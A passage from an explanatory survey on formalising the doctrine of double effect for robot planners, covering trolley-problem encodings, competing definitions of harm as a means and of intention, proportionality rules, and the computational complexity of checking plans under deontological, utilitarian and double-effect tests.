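The test distinguishes between two bombers in a war. The terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that this will kill the same number of civilians nearby. If the civilians had survived, the tactical bomber would still have ended the war but the terror bomber would not have, so only the terror bomber uses the deaths as a means.

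In another example, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the deaths caused by either would be enough to end the war. Pereira and Saptawijaya suppose that neither country had killed civilians, and find that the war would have continued. Supposing that neither of the two heavy men had died on the track also gives the right answer in that case. However, the modeller has to choose which harms to combine, whereas Lindner and colleagues' program searches for the relevant occurrences itself.

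*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) instead defines intention using the agent's preferences. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would prefer to do something else were that outcome going to happen anyway. Suppose the five on the track were going to live whatever the bystander did. Standing still would then total 5 + 1 = 6 and pushing would total 4, so she would rather not push, which means she intends their survival. Now suppose the heavy man were going to end up dead on the track even if she did nothing. If we count the −1 for pushing, a push totals 3 and standing still totals 4, so she would again rather not push. By this definition, she also intends that he be dead on the track.

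### The problem of closeness

The verdict on the footbridge depends partly on the combined fact "dead on the track". The man's body would stop the trolley even if he survived, so suppose we encode his position and his death separately:

- **Variables:** the man's position (bridge or track); the man (alive or dead); the five (alive or dead).
- **Push:** possible only if the man is on the bridge; moves him to the track and makes him dead.
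- **Outside event at time 1:** if the man is on the bridge, the five die.
- **Starting state:** the man on the bridge, everyone alive.
- **Goal:** the five alive.
- **Values:** man alive 1, man dead −1; five alive 5, five dead −5; both positions 0.

If the bystander pushes, the total is 5 − 1 = 4, as before. We find the means by removing each effect of the push in turn.

| Effect removed | Man's position | Man | The five | Goal |
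|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | track | dead | alive | reached |
| man dead | track | alive | alive | reached |
| man on the track | bridge | dead | dead | missed |

The test permits the push because no harmful fact is a means. The man's presence on the track is a means with a value of 0, and his death, which has a value of −1, isn't a means.

The last row is odd because the man dies without leaving the bridge. The encoding would be closer to Thomson's story if the push only moved him and the trolley killed him, but the test would still permit the push. Under the 2019 definition, the bystander's action would have no death among its effects to remove. If we removed the death from the trolley's effects instead, the five would still be safe.

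Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot thought that some harms are "too close" to what the agent intends for us to treat the two as morally different. According to Markoč, the same problem arises for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to appear dead until the enemy surrenders and would be delighted if they all turned out to have survived.

If a modeller gave "man on the track" a negative value, the test would forbid the push, but it would also forbid a plan in which a railway worker steps onto an empty track to wave a warning flag. If the modeller returns to the combined fact "dead on the track", she gets the verdict she wants, but only by deciding in advance that the man's death and his being on the track belong together.

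Several philosophers have looked for a general rule about which facts belong together. Markoč objects that accounts of closeness that rely on what would happen in all nearby possible worlds treat pulling the lever like pushing the man. Suppose that whenever the program removes a harm, it must also remove whatever made that harm inevitable. On the footbridge, removing the man's death would then mean removing his fall onto the track, so the five would die and the push would fail the test. But the man on the side track is trapped, so turning the trolley makes his death just as inevitable. Removing his death would mean leaving the trolley on its original course, so pulling the lever would fail the test too.

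William FitzPatrick proposed in 2006 that an agent who intends something must also intend any harm it naturally *constitutes*, meaning any harm it amounts to by physical law under normal conditions. Being hit by a speeding trolley normally amounts to being killed, but sending a trolley down a side track does not, because side tracks are usually empty. Markoč replies that the trapped man is an essential feature of the switch case, and that if we can ignore him, we can also suppose that the heavy man lands unhurt on a button that stops the trolley. The same difficulty would arise in a program, because somebody would have to specify which circumstances count as normal.

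Most of the rival definitions have the same weakness. Berreby and colleagues avoid it only because their model has a single crash that both stops the train and kills the heavy man. If the modeller divided the crash into two events, stopping the train would violate nobody's right and killing the man would prevent nothing, so the push would satisfy their rules about means. The definition based on preferences also gives a different answer when the man's death and his fall onto the track are separate facts. If he were going to die anyway but without falling onto the track, standing still would total −1 − 5 = −6, so the bystander would still want to push, and by this definition she does not intend his death.

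Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main definition does better because it removes the man himself, however many facts describe him. But removing a whole person can remove too much. Suppose a robot fetches Ben, who can stop the trolley with a hand brake, and splashes mud on him on the way. Without Ben nobody works the brake, so by this definition his muddy clothes are a means to saving the five. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

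### Quinn's direct agency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Warren Quinn suggested in 1989 that what matters is whether an agent deliberately involves people in something to further her purpose, and they come to harm partly because she involves them. He called this direct agency. The harm itself need not be useful to her. The bystander on the bridge, for example, doesn't need the heavy man to die, but she does need him to be in the trolley's path, and being there kills him.

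We can adapt this idea to the planning notation. A plan involves direct harmful agency if there is a fact *m* that meets three conditions:

1. *m* is a fact about some person, and an action in the plan makes it true.
2. *m* is a means to a goal.
3. If we remove *m* from the plan's effects, some harm to that person no longer holds in the final state.

The modeller has to record which facts are about which people, much as Lindner and Bentzen do in their model of Kant's principle, but *m* itself can have a value of 0. In the more faithful footbridge encoding, "man on the track" meets all three conditions, because without it the five die and the heavy man lives. In the switch case, the plan changes the position of the lever, which is not a fact about a person. Ben's muddy clothes are not a problem either, because if he did not work the brake, the five would die but he would still be muddy.

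The problem of closeness does not disappear completely. In the encoding where the push itself kills the man, he dies even if we remove his fall onto the track, so the third condition fails and the push passes the test. But we have a reason to reject that encoding without deciding whether his position and his death are morally the same thing, because it misdescribes how he dies.

Quinn thought that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but he did not mean to forbid it outright. A formal version could therefore require a higher total benefit from plans that involve direct agency, though someone would have to decide how much higher.

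The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty with the case of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. He involves himself in their protection, and this kills him, so he meets all three conditions. So does any patient who suffers side effects from the drug that cures her. Markoč's version of the view applies only to people who have not consented, so it exempts the soldier and a willing patient. The modeller would then need a variable for consent.

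A narrower version condemns only *using* people. It differs from Quinn's in a case from Foot, in which a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave. Five people behind him will drown in a rising flood unless they blow him up with dynamite. Quinn's version counts against the plan, because getting him out of the way is a means to their escape and it kills him. The narrower version does not condemn the plan, because the five would be better off if he had never been there and so are not using him. Markoč thinks it would be wrong to blow him up and treats this as an objection to the narrower version.

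Markoč also rejects Quinn's version. Its defenders say that the heavy man has a right not to serve a goal he hasn't chosen. Markoč replies that the man on the side track hasn't agreed to be sacrificed for that goal either, so if the heavy man may refuse, he may too. A program can detect the difference between the two cases, but detecting it doesn't answer Markoč's objection that the difference doesn't matter morally.

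### The loop case and triple effect

Thomson devised a version of the switch case that challenges all these definitions. The side track loops back towards the five, and a heavy man is on the loop, where his body would stop the trolley. Without him, the trolley would go round and kill the five from the other side. According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, most moral philosophers think the bystander may divert the trolley, and so did 56 per cent of the people in one experiment.

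In Pereira and Saptawijaya's program, the five would not have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man. Hitting him is therefore a means, and under double effect the bystander may not divert the trolley. This verdict depends on testing whether the man is hit rather than whether he dies. If they had added his death as a separate result of being hit and tested that instead, diverting would have passed, because the five would be safe even if he survived.

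Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to permit diverting the trolley in this case. She distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm will occur from acting *because* it will occur. The bystander may divert the trolley because it will hit the man, as long as she does not divert it in order to hit him.

To express this, Pereira and Saptawijaya check whether the agent put the man in the trolley's path. He was already on the loop, so the diverted trolley would hit him without anyone pushing him there, and diverting it is permissible. In a contrasting case, the loop is empty and the agent also pushes a man onto it. The trolley would not have hit him without the push, so that plan is impermissible.

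This gives the verdicts they want, but it replaces Kamm's distinction with a different one. Two bystanders could divert the trolley onto the same loop, one because it will hit the man and the other in order to hit him. The program would give both the same verdict, because their actions are identical. The check also seems too lenient in other cases. The same reasoning would permit a terror bomber to attack a city, because nobody brings the civilians there. Kamm's doctrine should forbid the attack, because the bomber acts in order to kill the civilians.

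The other definitions don't reproduce Kamm's distinction either. Berreby and colleagues leave triple effect to future work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their principle subsumes it, but their definition forbids diverting the trolley, because the five die if we remove the man from the loop. Lindner and colleagues' 2019 definition permits diverting the trolley only because the trolley does the killing, and for the same reason the definition would permit the bystander to push a man onto the loop first.

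The adapted version of Quinn's test comes closer to the usual verdicts, but its result in the loop case depends on whether *m* must be an effect of the agent's own actions or can also be an effect of an outside event. In the following table, the trolley and the bomb are outside events that cause the deaths, and being hit and dying are separate facts.

| Plan | Only the agent's own effects | Outside events as well |
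|---|---|---|
| pull the lever in the switch case | passes | passes |
| push the heavy man off the footbridge | fails | fails |
| divert the trolley onto the loop | passes | fails |
| push a man onto the loop, then divert the trolley | fails | fails |
| plant a time bomb to terrorise the enemy | passes | fails |

The narrower version gives the usual verdicts on all four trolley plans but permits the time bomb. The broader one forbids the time bomb but also forbids diverting the trolley onto the loop. In both plans, the agent arranges for something dangerous to hit people who are already there. But the trolley was already threatening the five, whereas the bomb threatened nobody until the agent planted it. A modeller could record which dangers the agent created and include the effects of outside events only for those dangers. That would permit the loop and forbid the bomb, but since hitting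 the victims is a means to the goal in both plans, the verdicts would then depend on where the danger came from.

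## The double-effect test as a whole

The rule against using harm as a means is one part of the principle of double effect. A program that applies the whole principle must also judge the action itself, the agent's intentions and the balance of good and harm. A plan fails if it violates any of these conditions.

### Tests for single actions

*The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) applies the principle to a dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied with robots. Bentzen's model contains actions, causes, intentions and utilities, so a program can decide whether an action is permissible by checking whether a formula is true. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen recommends double effect for disasters and military settings, where many lives may be at stake, and a stricter rule for self-driving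 cars and many rescue robots. The stricter rule requires a robot to make things better for most of the people involved and worse for nobody.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built the principle into the HERA software library. The modeller lists the consequences of each action and what the agent intends by it. An action causes a consequence if the consequence would not have happened without it. The action is permissible if

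1. its own value is not negative,
2. the agent intends nothing bad by it,
3. the agent intends something good by it,
4. none of its bad consequences causes a good one, and
5. the consequences it causes have a positive total value.

Pulling the lever in the switch case passes, with a total of 5 − 1 = 4. HERA forbids a robot to lie to an elderly man like Frank to get him to exercise. If the modeller marks the lie as bad, the plan violates condition 1. If she marks the man's false belief as bad instead, the plan violates condition 4, because that belief makes him exercise.

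In another of their examples, a boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. HERA permits throwing him overboard. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel explain that this does not cause his death, because he would have died anyway. But their formulas would permit it even if he alone could have reached a life raft as the boat went down. In that case, throwing him overboard would cause his death, but his death would still not be a means, because the boat stays afloat by being lighter. Three people live and one dies, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the action passes, which is another instance of the problem of closeness.

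The condition on means can also be far too strict. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, used Bentzen's conditions to control a smart home. In one test the house was on fire in the dark, and people could leave only if the lights were on. Their safety was worth 10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but the program ruled this out because having the lights on had a negative value and was a means to people's safety. The plan also broke the rule against intending anything bad, because the model listed "lights on" as one of the house's intentions.

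The developers could not agree on a solution at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to a side effect, and the evacuation passes with a total of 9. This solves the problem for one house but leaves the underlying fault, which is that the condition applies to every negative value, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine as a principle about grave harms, such as causing someone's death. A modeller could apply the condition only to harms worse than some threshold, but she would have to choose the threshold.

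### The five conditions for plans

For whole plans, Lindner and colleagues combine several of the tests already described. The table applies their five conditions to the two trolley cases.

| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the heavy man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No action in the plan has a negative value | passes (0) | fails (−1) |
| 2. At least one goal fact has a positive value | passes (five alive, 5) | passes (five alive, 5) |
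| 3. No goal fact has a negative value | passes | passes |
| 4. No harm in the final state is a means to a goal fact | passes | fails |
| 5. The final state has a positive total, *u*(*s*ₙ) > 0 | passes (4) | passes (4) |

Pulling the lever is therefore permissible and pushing the man is not. The program can give two reasons against the push: pushing is bad in itself, and the plan uses the man's death.

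Both reasons for rejecting the push depend on how the modeller encodes it. If the modeller divides the push into three harmless movements, the plan satisfies condition 1. If the modeller records the man's position and his death as separate facts, the plan satisfies condition 4. With both changes, the plan satisfies all five conditions, although the bystander's behaviour is the same.

It is unclear whether the test should apply to an agent who does nothing. Doing nothing totals −4 in both trolley cases, so it would fail condition 5. The bystander on the footbridge would then have no permissible option, since pushing is forbidden too. But the definition refers to the goal state a plan reaches, and doing nothing does not reach the goal. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel list doing nothing as "not applicable" in their table of verdicts, though they also describe it as permissible.

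Condition 2 rules out some harmless plans. A robot that moves a vase from one shelf to another has a goal worth 0, so its plan fails. Mangan meant his conditions for actions that have both a good and a bad effect, so a program could apply the test only to plans that cause some harm.

### Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judge an action by its effects up to a chosen time *H*, which they call the horizon. Their conditions are:

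- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net utility up to the horizon is greater than a chosen positive number γ.
- **F3:** The agent intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad effect (F3b).
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- **F5:** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that she did not have to act.

An action satisfies F3b if the program cannot prove that the agent intends something bad. F1 works similarly, so an action that nobody has listed as forbidden will pass. The printed formula for F1 has one negation too many. Read literally, it lets an action pass only if the program cannot prove that the action is allowed, but the wording beside it makes the intended meaning clear.

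Under a note to F3a, F2 must still hold when we ignore every good effect except the intended one, so an agent cannot justify harm by pointing to a good effect it did not intend. The test for plans lacks this requirement.

F5 has no formula, because it would require the program to reason about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) still leaves the formula for future work. Both papers explain the condition by adding that the action is "unavoidable", but that is a different requirement, since an agent may hate an action she could easily avoid or enjoy one she could not.

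F2 has a more serious problem. The printed formula is

Σ (Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for facts *f* that the action begins − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for facts *f* that it ends) > γ,

where the outer sum runs over every moment *y* from just after the action to the horizon, and μ is the utility of a fact at that moment. An action that cures a headache gets credit for ending something bad. But an action that prevents a headache neither begins nor ends one, so it gets no credit.

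This affects the paper's own trolley scenarios, where two people are on the main track and a third can die in their place. Each death is worth −1 at every moment after it happens, and everything else is worth 0. The two people are alive when the agent acts, so switching the trolley doesn't end their deaths. The printed sum can't exceed 0, and γ is 0.5, so switching fails F2. It also fails the printed formula for F3a, which counts the intended good only if it is among the facts that the action begins or ends.

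Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that switching passes the test. They simulated each scenario with and without the action, so they probably meant to compare the two. The trolley reaches the two people on the main track at moments 4 and 5 or, if the agent switches it, the third person at moment 6. With a horizon of 10, the totals are −7 − 6 = −13 without the switch and −5 with it, a gain of 8. With a horizon of 20, the gain is 18. The corrected formula gives the right verdict, but a longer horizon makes the same threshold easier to reach. The method does have the advantage of counting temporary pain for as long as it lasts.

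The model of the switch scenario contained 39 formulas and the footbridge model 38. Simulating the switch scenario took 0.591 seconds without the action and 1.116 seconds with it. The footbridge scenario took 0.602 and 0.801 seconds. The theorem prover, ShadowProver, then took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both scenarios together. The scenarios differ only on F4, and ShadowProver took 0.49 seconds to show that switching satisfies it and 0.055 seconds to show that pushing does not. The whole calculation took just over four seconds, but each scenario involves only one action and three people at risk.

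Bringsjord and colleagues applied the same conditions to an imagined AI system that controls guns. In one simulation, the program proved in less than a second that it had to lock an attacker's rifle. In the other, it took 3 seconds to prove that it should let someone kill the attacker to save four law enforcement officers. The second verdict depends on the definition of a means. The attacker's death is not a means under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition, because the officers would be safe if he were absent. Under Lindner and colleagues' definition, it is a means if he would keep shooting were he present but not killed. Mangan and Connell disagreed about self-defence for much the same reason.

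### How much good is enough

Mangan requires a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm. Condition 5 of the test for plans requires only that the total utility of the final state be positive, and that total includes people the plan does not affect.

If the bystander saves the one man by sending the trolley into the five, her plan totals −4 and fails. If a hundred people are also asleep in a nearby town, and their being alive is worth 100, the total becomes 100 + 1 − 5 = 96. Pulling the lever is neutral, the goal is good and the five deaths are not a means, so the plan now passes all five conditions, even though doing nothing would have scored 100 − 1 + 5 = 104.

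HERA avoids this by adding up only the consequences that the action causes. Dennis and Fisher add up every consequence that holds, so their version has the same fault as the test for plans. A third method subtracts the total for doing nothing from the total for the plan. The next table compares the methods on this case, the ordinary switch case, and a version of the switch case in which deaths keep their negative values but survival is worth 0.

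| What must be above zero | Kill five to save one, with 100 unaffected people | Switch case | Switch case with survival worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| total for the final state | 96, passes | 4, passes | −1, fails |
| total for what the action causes | −4, fails | 4, passes | −1, fails |
| net change from doing nothing | −8, fails | 8, passes | 4, passes |

Net change is the best of these, because it alone forbids killing the five and permits both versions of the switch case, but it is still a low standard. Each life saved or lost changes the total by 2, so a plan that kills five people to save six has a net change of 12 − 10 = 2. Many people would deny that this gain is a proportionate reason for the five deaths.

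Requiring the gains to be at least twice the losses works better than requiring a net change of more than 3. Both rules forbid killing five to save six, where the gains are 12 and the losses are 10. But the net-change rule also forbids a robot to make someone a cup of tea worth 1, even though this harms nobody. The ratio rule permits the tea because there are no losses, and it permits the switch case, which has gains of 10 and a loss of 2. However, a ratio of three or four would give the same three verdicts, and the doctrine does not specify which to use.

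A single ratio also leaves out much of what theologians consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Peter Cataldo finds five considerations in the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. A sum of utilities represents only the first. Critics of the doctrine argue that once we state the principles that justify a particular harm, those principles alone determine whether it is permissible. In a formal test, the modeller supplies these principles when she chooses the utilities and the ratio.

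Another problem is that a plan with several actions can pass because the benefits of one action offset the harm of an unrelated one. Suppose the bystander who kills five people to save one also delivers medicine that saves twenty patients. Compared with doing nothing, the gains are 2 + 40 = 42 and the losses are 10, so the plan easily passes if the required ratio is two. But she could deliver the medicine without pulling the lever, and the total would be 8 higher. We can rule out such plans by requiring a plan to score at least as well as each of its sub-plans. This would still permit pulling the lever in the original switch case, where the only sub-plan is doing nothing.

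### Choosing the less harmful plan

A less harmful plan might not be a sub-plan. Suppose the bystander at the switch can choose between two levers, either of which saves the five. One sends the trolley towards one man, and the other sends it towards two.

| Course of action | Total | Five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| first lever, one man dies | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 | passes |
| second lever, two men die | 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 | passes |
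| do nothing, the five die | −5 + 1 + 2 = −2 | fails condition 5 |

The bystander may therefore kill two people when killing one would have saved the same five. Requiring gains of at least twice the losses wouldn't rule this out, since pulling the second lever gains 10 and loses 4. Conditions F1 to F4, with F2 corrected, also permit pulling the second lever.

Connell's condition on intention says that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. To formalise this, we could forbid a plan if another plan reaches the same goal, avoids some of the harm and adds no new harm. This would require the bystander to shout a warning that saves the man on the side track. But it doesn't forbid pulling the second lever, because pulling the first kills someone whom the second would have spared. To forbid that, we need to add up the harms and reject any plan that causes more total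 harm than another plan with the same goal.

Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses his argument. Suppose a bomber can destroy a whole weapons factory and kill ten civilians, or leave one workshop standing and kill two. If the goal is to destroy the whole factory, a comparison limited to plans that achieve the goal would not include the smaller raid. To apply Walzer's requirement, the modeller would have to include plans that fall short and decide how much of the goal the agent should give up to save a life.

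To apply any of these rules, a program must look for other plans. The five conditions do not require this, but F5 would if its formula required the action to be unavoidable.

### Reading intentions from goals

Conditions 2 and 3 are meant to test the agent's intentions, but they use only the stated goal. The bystander who pulls the lever to kill the man on the side track would therefore pass if someone changed her stated goal to "the five alive" and left everything else the same.

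The goal also affects whether a harm counts as a means. Suppose the bystander on the footbridge calls an ambulance and then pushes the heavy man in three neutral steps, before the trolley arrives. The model uses the combined fact "dead on the track", and calling the ambulance is worth 1. If the goal is to have called an ambulance and to keep the five alive, the plan fails condition 4. If the modeller leaves out the purpose of the push, so that the goal is only to have called an ambulance, the man's death is not a means to the goal. The total value is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, and the plan passes all five conditions.

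HERA would still forbid this plan, because its condition on means covers every good consequence, whether or not the agent intends it. F4 is equally broad. But a condition this broad can also forbid too much. Suppose that, in the switch case, the man on the side track has a nephew who will inherit his house, and the modeller gives the inheritance a value of 1. The man's death now causes something good, so HERA forbids the bystander to pull the lever, even if she has never heard of the nephew. The test for plans permits it, because the inheritance is not part of her goal.

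Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities can't replace stated intentions. Winning a million dollars would have high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. A program therefore needs separate information about intentions. It can take this from a planner's goal, but to check a system when only its actions are observable, it has to rely on the system's own reports about itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention using the agent's beliefs about what causes what.

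### Whether intentions matter

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Under double effect, that system acts impermissibly and the other acts permissibly, although they do the same thing with the same result.

Thomson thought verdicts like this were a mistake. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be strange to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory but not if he intends to kill the children. He wants to know whether to drop the bombs, and they will do the same damage whatever he intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention can show what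 is wrong with someone's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible action impermissible. Markoč calls the general position the Irrelevance Thesis. If it is correct, conditions 2 and 3 are ways of assessing the agent and should not affect whether her plan is permissible.

There is still a practical reason to check a planner's goal. If the man on the side track steps clear, a planner whose goal is to save the five has nothing more to do, while one whose goal is to kill him will search for another way to do it. A robot should therefore refuse the second goal even when the first plan it produces is harmless. But this is a reason not to give the robot that goal, and Thomson could accept it without changing her mind about the lever.

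Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, replies to the objection by using the intentions an agent could have instead of those she actually has. We can adapt this idea to plans by saying that a plan passes if some goal satisfies the five conditions and every action in the plan is necessary for that goal. The bystander who hates the man on the side track may then pull the lever, because someone could pull it to save the five. The pilot may bomb the factory, whatever he privately wants, if the benefit is proportionate. But he may not bomb a town with no military target to frighten the enemy, because the only good the bombing could do would come from the deaths. The plan to call an ambulance and push the heavy man also fails, because the push is necessary only for saving the five.

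Another reply drops intentions and treats double effect as a claim about which benefits can justify a harm. On this view, a benefit produced by harming someone else counts for less, or not at all, so a program could leave it out of the total. In the footbridge case, the program would exclude the survival of the five, leaving −1, so the push would fail. In the switch case with the nephew, it would exclude only the inheritance, leaving 5 − 1 = 4, so pulling the lever would pass. Neither result depends on the stated goal. The smart home would still not evacuate if the program counted the electricity bill as a harm, but the view concerns harm to other people, so the modeller has a reason not to count it.

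## The cost of the tests and the search for plans that pass

A robot that has to act within seconds can only use a test its program can finish in that time. Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the problem gets larger. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. Someone who takes every ingredient he likes has to consider each one once, so 30 ingredients take 30 steps. But ingredients that taste good alone may taste awful together, so to be sure of the best salad he may have to compare every combination. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second, and each extra ingredient doubles the number.

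### The complexity classes and the results

A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Linear time, where the steps grow in proportion to the input, is the best case that matters here. Three larger classes cover the other tests:

- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take much longer.
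- **co-NP** contains questions where every "no" has such a proof.
- **PSPACE** contains questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and we can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for the complete problems of these three classes, but nobody has proved it.

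Lindner and colleagues work out how hard it is to check a given plan under each principle.

| Test | Difficulty | What the program may have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| deontological | linear time | the value of each action in the plan |
| do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | every selection of actions to leave out |
| do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | every selection of effects to remove |
| double effect | co-NP-complete | every selection of effects to remove, plus four quick conditions |
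| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | every course of action that might avoid a harm |
| utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | every course of action that might score higher |

The utilitarian test is probably harder to run than the double-effect test, even though it has only one condition and double effect has five. To apply double effect, a program only has to alter the plan it was given. The utilitarian test requires it to look for a better plan, which may be enormously longer than the one given. Thirty variables with two values each allow over a billion states, and the shortest route to the best state might pass through a large share of the others.

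### Why the utilitarian test is as hard as planning

Lindner and colleagues prove that the utilitarian test is PSPACE-hard by turning ordinary planning problems into moral ones. A concrete example illustrates their abstract construction. Suppose we want to know whether a robot can get a parcel out of a crowded warehouse. We give every existing action and fact a value of 0 and add two tokens, worth 1 each once the robot has them. The robot can take the red token at any time, but it can take the blue one only when the parcel is out. Its goal is to have the red token.

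Suppose the plan being tested is the single step "take the red token", which totals 1. If the robot can get the parcel out, it could collect both tokens and total 2, so the plan fails. If it cannot, no plan totals more than 1, so this one passes. A fast way to test this one-step plan would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the warehouse problem has a solution, and deciding whether a SAS+ task has a solution is PSPACE-complete. The test also needs no more than polynomial memory, because a program can explore an alternative one action at a time and store only the current state.

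The proof for the Asimovian test is similar. We count it as harmful if the parcel is still in the warehouse at the end, and we test the plan of doing nothing. This plan fails exactly when the robot could have got the parcel out. One sentence of the printed proof states the reverse, but the rest makes the intended claim clear. To run the test, a program can use an ordinary planner once for each harm in the final state to look for any plan that ends without that harm.

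### Why the do-no-harm test is hard

A single sub-plan that avoids a harm is enough to show that a plan fails the do-no-harm test. A program can check such a sub-plan quickly by running it, so the test is in co-NP. Finding the sub-plan is hard, as Lindner and colleagues show using 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3SAT asks whether we can set some variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition lists three settings and holds if we make at least one of them.

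A smaller example with two settings per condition shows the method. A fire alarm is off at the start, and its being off has a value of −1. A robot's plan has four steps:

1. Turn on switch A.
2. Turn on switch B.
3. Press a button, which turns on the alarm if at least one switch is on and at least one is off.
4. Turn the alarm off.

The plan ends with the alarm off. So does every sub-plan that keeps step 4 or leaves out step 3. The remaining sub-plans press the button and leave out step 4:

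| Switches the robot turns on | At least one on? | At least one off? | Alarm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | no | off |
| A only | yes | yes | on |
| B only | yes | yes | on |
| neither | no | yes | off |

Two sub-plans avoid the harm, so the plan fails. With a hundred switches and several hundred conditions, a program would have to find out whether any selection of switches meets all the conditions, which is the 3SAT problem. The plan passes only if no selection does.

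The construction in the 2019 paper contains a small error. An action called G serves as the button, but when all the conditions hold, it sets the harmful fact to true, as does the last action in the plan. Since the fact is also true at the start, no sub-plan could avoid the harm, and every plan of this form would pass whether or not the 3SAT problem had a solution. The argument works if G instead makes the harmful fact false, so the result still holds.

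Lindner and colleagues only sketch the hardness proof for the do-no-instrumental-harm test. The program removes effects instead of actions, and those effects trigger outside events that set the variables. The same construction works for double effect if the goal is worth 2. The plan then has a good goal and a positive total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the verdict depends only on whether the harm is a means.

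Some improvements to the double-effect test would make it harder to compute. If we require a plan to score at least as well as each of its sub-plans, the test stays in co-NP, because one better sub-plan proves that a plan fails. But if we forbid a plan whenever *any* plan with the same goal causes less harm, the program has to search all possible plans. Suppose the robot in the warehouse story can reach its goal at once by a harmful action, or harmlessly once the parcel is out. The harmful plan passes only if the parcel cannot leave the warehouse, so this version of the test is PSPACE-hard. Connell's requirement to avoid unnecessary harm is therefore much harder to check than the ban on using harm as a means.

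### What worst-case results leave open

These results describe how the computation needed grows in the hardest cases, but many real cases are easy. If a plan ends with no harmful facts, we can tell that it passes the do-no-harm test without any search. The same is true of the utilitarian test if every variable ends with its best possible value, since no state could score higher.

Stenseke points out that an exponential-time method can be practical when the input is small, and that a method taking *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable even though nobody could use it. Some problems are exponential in only one part of the input. In the do-no-harm test, for example, the number of sub-plans depends on the length of the plan and not on the number of variables. A program can therefore check a ten-step plan in a world with many variables, provided it can simulate that world quickly.

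The linear-time test for deontology is quick partly because the modeller has already decided which actions are bad. Stenseke makes a related point about rules of the form "in situation X, do Y", which take almost no time to follow, but only if the agent can recognise X and if Y is right every time X occurs. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius contrast the linear-time result with a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, which found that both deontology and consequentialism need exponential time in the worst case. They conclude that researchers still understand the complexity of ethics poorly.

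Other rules need more calculation. An agent could follow the Golden Rule by checking how each of its possible actions would affect everyone's preferences. Stenseke counts 80 billion checks for two possible actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, and the agent would first have to know everyone's preferences.

An agent can also work out a rule once and store it. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations and gave the consequences of actions random values between −40 and +40, which the agents did not know at first. One agent tried every action, then compared all their values each time a situation came up. Another saved the best action for each situation as a rule. Over 300 decisions, both settled on the best actions, but the second took a twentieth as many steps as the first. A third agent took any action it knew to have a positive value. It was also faster than the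 first, but its results were worse.

The saved rules work only while situations recur and actions keep the same consequences. The agents also learned by trying every action, which Stenseke and Balkenius recommend only where no action could be disastrous, as pushing someone off a bridge would be.

### Searching for a harmless plan

Besides checking plans, a robot has to find one that passes. For the deontological test, a programmer can delete the bad actions and run an ordinary planner with the remaining actions. This does not work for the do-no-harm test, because whether an action causes harm depends on the rest of the plan.

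Benninger built a planner for this test by modifying A*, a standard search method. A* extends partial plans one action at a time, starting with whichever looks cheapest. Benninger added a moral penalty to the estimated cost:

estimated cost = cost so far + *w* × penalty + estimated cost still to come.

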